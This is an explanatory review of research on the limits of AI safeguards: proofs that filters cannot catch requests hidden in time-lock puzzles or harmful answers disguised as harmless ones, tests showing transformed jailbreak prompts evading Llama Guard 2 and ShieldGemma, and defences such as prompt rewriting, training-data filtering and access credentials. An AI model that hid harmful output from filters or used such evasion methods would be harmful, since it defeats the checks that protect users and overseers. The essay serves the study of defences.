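Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove limits that don't require the user and the model to share a secret. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. In the best-known version, the solver has to compute

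$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

which is the remainder when r, squared t times in a row, is divided by n. The number n is the product of two primes. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, but the creator knows them and can take a shortcut.

For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with r and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 16. The creator divides 2^10, or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves 4, and then computes 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the solver has to do vastly more work than the creator.

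In the proof about prompt filters, the puzzle hides a harmful request. A suitable puzzle looks just like the random numbers that a program uses to sample tokens, so the program can use the puzzle instead and still produce an ordinary-looking prompt. The target model recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and answers the hidden request. Ball and colleagues prove that a filter much faster than the model can't distinguish such prompts from harmless ones.

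The proof shows only that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model that this kind of filter can't protect. That model has a built-in procedure for finding and solving hidden puzzles, which ordinary chatbots don't have. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is therefore stronger than the theorem.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), accepts that its model may seem contrived. But it argues that cryptographic weaknesses that looked artificial have often led to real attacks, and cites the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

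The result for output filters is stronger in one respect, because it applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. Starting from any harmless model, Ball and colleagues construct another whose answers are harmful but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the harmless model's answers. "Harmful" here refers to effects in the world that neither the filter nor the model has nearly enough time to compute. One of their examples is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They recognise that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that catches a plainly written bomb recipe.

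Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that safety needs resources comparable to those devoted to capability. The first conclusion is a good argument against replacing safety training with filtering. In both proofs, the model acts on hidden requests or disguises harmful output, and a filter that sees only text can't change how the model behaves. Training might, though the proofs don't show that it would. Ball and colleagues also describe later work in which researchers used a similar idea against several commercial chatbots, whose own safety training failed to stop it.

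The second conclusion goes further than the proofs, which don't establish that a filter with more compute would succeed. They also don't rule out low-compute safeguards inside the model, such as Anthropic's linear probe.

Ball and colleagues also tested two small open filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them, and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers transformed the prompts in ways a capable model could reverse, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88%, and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. The test shows that small filters can miss requests in unfamiliar forms. It isn't strong evidence for the theorem, because none of these transformations requires the slow computation the proof depends on.

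### Defences that rewrite prompts

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that if such a defence is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it can't make every answer safe.

To see why, imagine all prompts on a line from 0 to 1. A prompt's position is the harm score of the model's answer, and scores below 0.5 count as safe. The defence must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because it is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, which doesn't count as safe.

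This is a very small failure. A continuous defence can lower every score above 0.5 to exactly 0.5. If answers become dangerous only at 0.6, that defence prevents every dangerous answer. Bhatt and colleagues recommend setting the threshold low enough that answers exactly at it are still harmless.

They also prove that some prompts stay strictly above the threshold if

$$G > \ell\,(K+1)$$

Here G is how steeply the harm score rises at the boundary, ℓ is the most the defence changes the score per unit of distance it moves a prompt, and K limits how far apart the defence can move two similar prompts. In the example all three equal 1, so the condition isn't met.

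They tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, with a map of 82 kinds of prompt. The theorem predicted that three of them would still be unsafe after a certain smooth defence, and all three were. In total, the defence left 68 of the 82 unsafe, because it moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that reduces harm fastest. Another defence, which could move prompts in larger jumps, left none unsafe. The theorem allows this because a defence that jumps isn't continuous.

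Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, so the mathematics is sound, but it covers few real safeguards. They explicitly exclude blocklists, output filters, safety training and discontinuous classifiers, such as one that accepts a prompt but blocks a very similar one.

Real prompts are separate strings, not points on a line, so the paper also proves a version that doesn't assume continuity. In that version, a defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a drawback, since the defence is meant to replace harmful prompts with harmless ones.

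### An argument from Gödel

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) extends this result to AI and concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any set of safeguards, including training.

The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of Gödel's result, which is about statements of the form "every program that outputs text x is longer than n bits". Suppose a reliable checker could confirm a proof of such a statement for n = 1 million. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one that the checker confirmed, and output its x. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the statement would be false. The checker therefore can't confirm any such statement, although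 infinitely many of them are true.

Chaitin's statements are about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing how long that program must be. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt lets no harmful prompt through, even though it can't prove Chaitin's statements. Vassilev's search program also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, so the argument assumes there is a way to identify them. The conclusion that harmful prompts will evade any safeguards therefore doesn't follow from the proof. A second version of the proof, for prompts of limited length, has the same gap.

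In *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, NIST advises organisations to keep looking for new attacks and updating their safeguards. This is good advice, but the UK AI Security Institute's test results are better evidence for it than the proof.

### What the worst cases leave open

These proofs all concern worst cases. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not be able to find or exploit the programs that a filter can't classify, and Vassilev points out that the Gödel-style proof gives attackers no method to follow. In practice, it matters a great deal how hard a weakness is to find, and this varied greatly between models in FAR.AI's tests.

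Defenders of safety training can make the same reply, since Wolf and colleagues' mixture theorem also proves only that a harmful prompt exists. Anyone who rejects training because some prompt might defeat it should reject general-purpose filters too. If filters are acceptable because such prompts are hard to find, training should also be judged by how hard they are to find.

Narrow systems avoid some of the limits. If staff have approved every possible answer, no single answer can contain unapproved text, although Glukhov and colleagues warn that checking every combination of answers may be impossible. Rules about actions are more robust still. For example, whether a refund goes to the original payment method doesn't depend on what the surrounding text means. Several small refunds could add up to a large one, but a system that records every call can also limit the total.

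### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A model can't disguise or split up information that it doesn't have. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models ignorant of potentially dangerous biology by removing documents from their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They then gave the models a public test with harmless questions whose answers indicate knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

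A program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version of the filter removed all of them, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on biology questions that didn't list the possible answers in the prompt.

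The main benefit of filtering pretraining data is that the protection is much harder to undo than refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier methods applied after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth as much of this training.

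They also compared data filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal activations on harmful subjects. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. Unlike filters on prompts and answers, data filtering can therefore protect models that anyone can download.

The protection isn't permanent. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues say that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect getting good training data to be the larger obstacle, because the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

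Filtered models can also use information supplied in the prompt, and they did well on the biology questions when given a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied passages. If the information is easy to find, though, an attacker can read it without the model.

Removing documents from the training data can keep a model from learning particular facts, but it does not seem to prevent harmful behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. Filtering would therefore not stop a model from writing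 a fraudulent letter to a grandmother.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model doesn't provide a hard guarantee either, but a prompt that overcomes a refusal is much less useful to an attacker if the model has nothing to reveal. A more serious concern is that a very capable model might work out the missing facts from related science. The experiments can't settle this because they used small models and mostly multiple-choice questions.

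Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide some evidence about larger models. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it from the training data by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, while harming other abilities less. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest, it multiplied the computation needed to reach the same level of medical ability by 7,000. The filtered models could still learn through alignment training how to respond to medical questions, so data filtering and safety training can work together.

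Deciding what to remove from training data is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives the example of a filter that caught 98% of the targeted material and removed more than 8% of the training data, but 56% of what it removed was harmless. The paper proposes instead storing the unwanted knowledge in chosen parts of the network during training, so that developers can delete those parts afterwards. Related methods have worked even when only half of the harmful examples had labels, because unlabelled examples tend to affect the same parts of the network.

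### Deciding who gets access

Removing knowledge also takes it away from people with good reasons to want it. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question, and the same answer would help both. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyse this problem. A service has to decide whether to answer before it knows how the person asking will use the answer, and attackers can copy the requests and conversation histories of honest users.

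Suppose a service answers 95% of professionals' requests on some subject. If attackers can make their requests look exactly the same, it will answer 95% of theirs too, and it can't refuse more of them without also refusing more professionals. Wu and colleagues conclude that a service can't combine useful capability, reliable safety and open access when it relies only on evidence that attackers can copy.

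This is probably the impossibility result that matters most in practice, because it doesn't depend on an unusual model or a hidden code. It applies to safety training as much as to filters, since both work from the same words. It doesn't apply to requests that have no legitimate use, which a service can refuse without harming anyone.

Their remedy is a credential that is hard to copy and that predicts how people will use the answers. If the service in the example answers only people with a credential, and 2% of attackers get one, it answers 1.9% of attackers' requests instead of 95%. A small risk remains unless the credential perfectly separates honest users from attackers.

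*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes how such a system might work. The service sorts each answer into a risk category, then checks whether the user has the verification that category requires, such as proof of employment at a research institution or an identity check like those banks carry out. Verified identities would also make it harder to split a harmful task across many accounts.

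The title is too optimistic. A classifier still has to choose the category, so a disguised answer could end up in the wrong one. Attackers can steal or borrow credentials, and a few verified professionals may have bad intentions. Honest people without an institution behind them, such as independent researchers, could lose access. A company also can't check who uses a model that anyone can download.

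For models that run on a company's own computers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company remove dangerous material from the training data and keep it in a separate database, which the model could search only when working for a trusted user.
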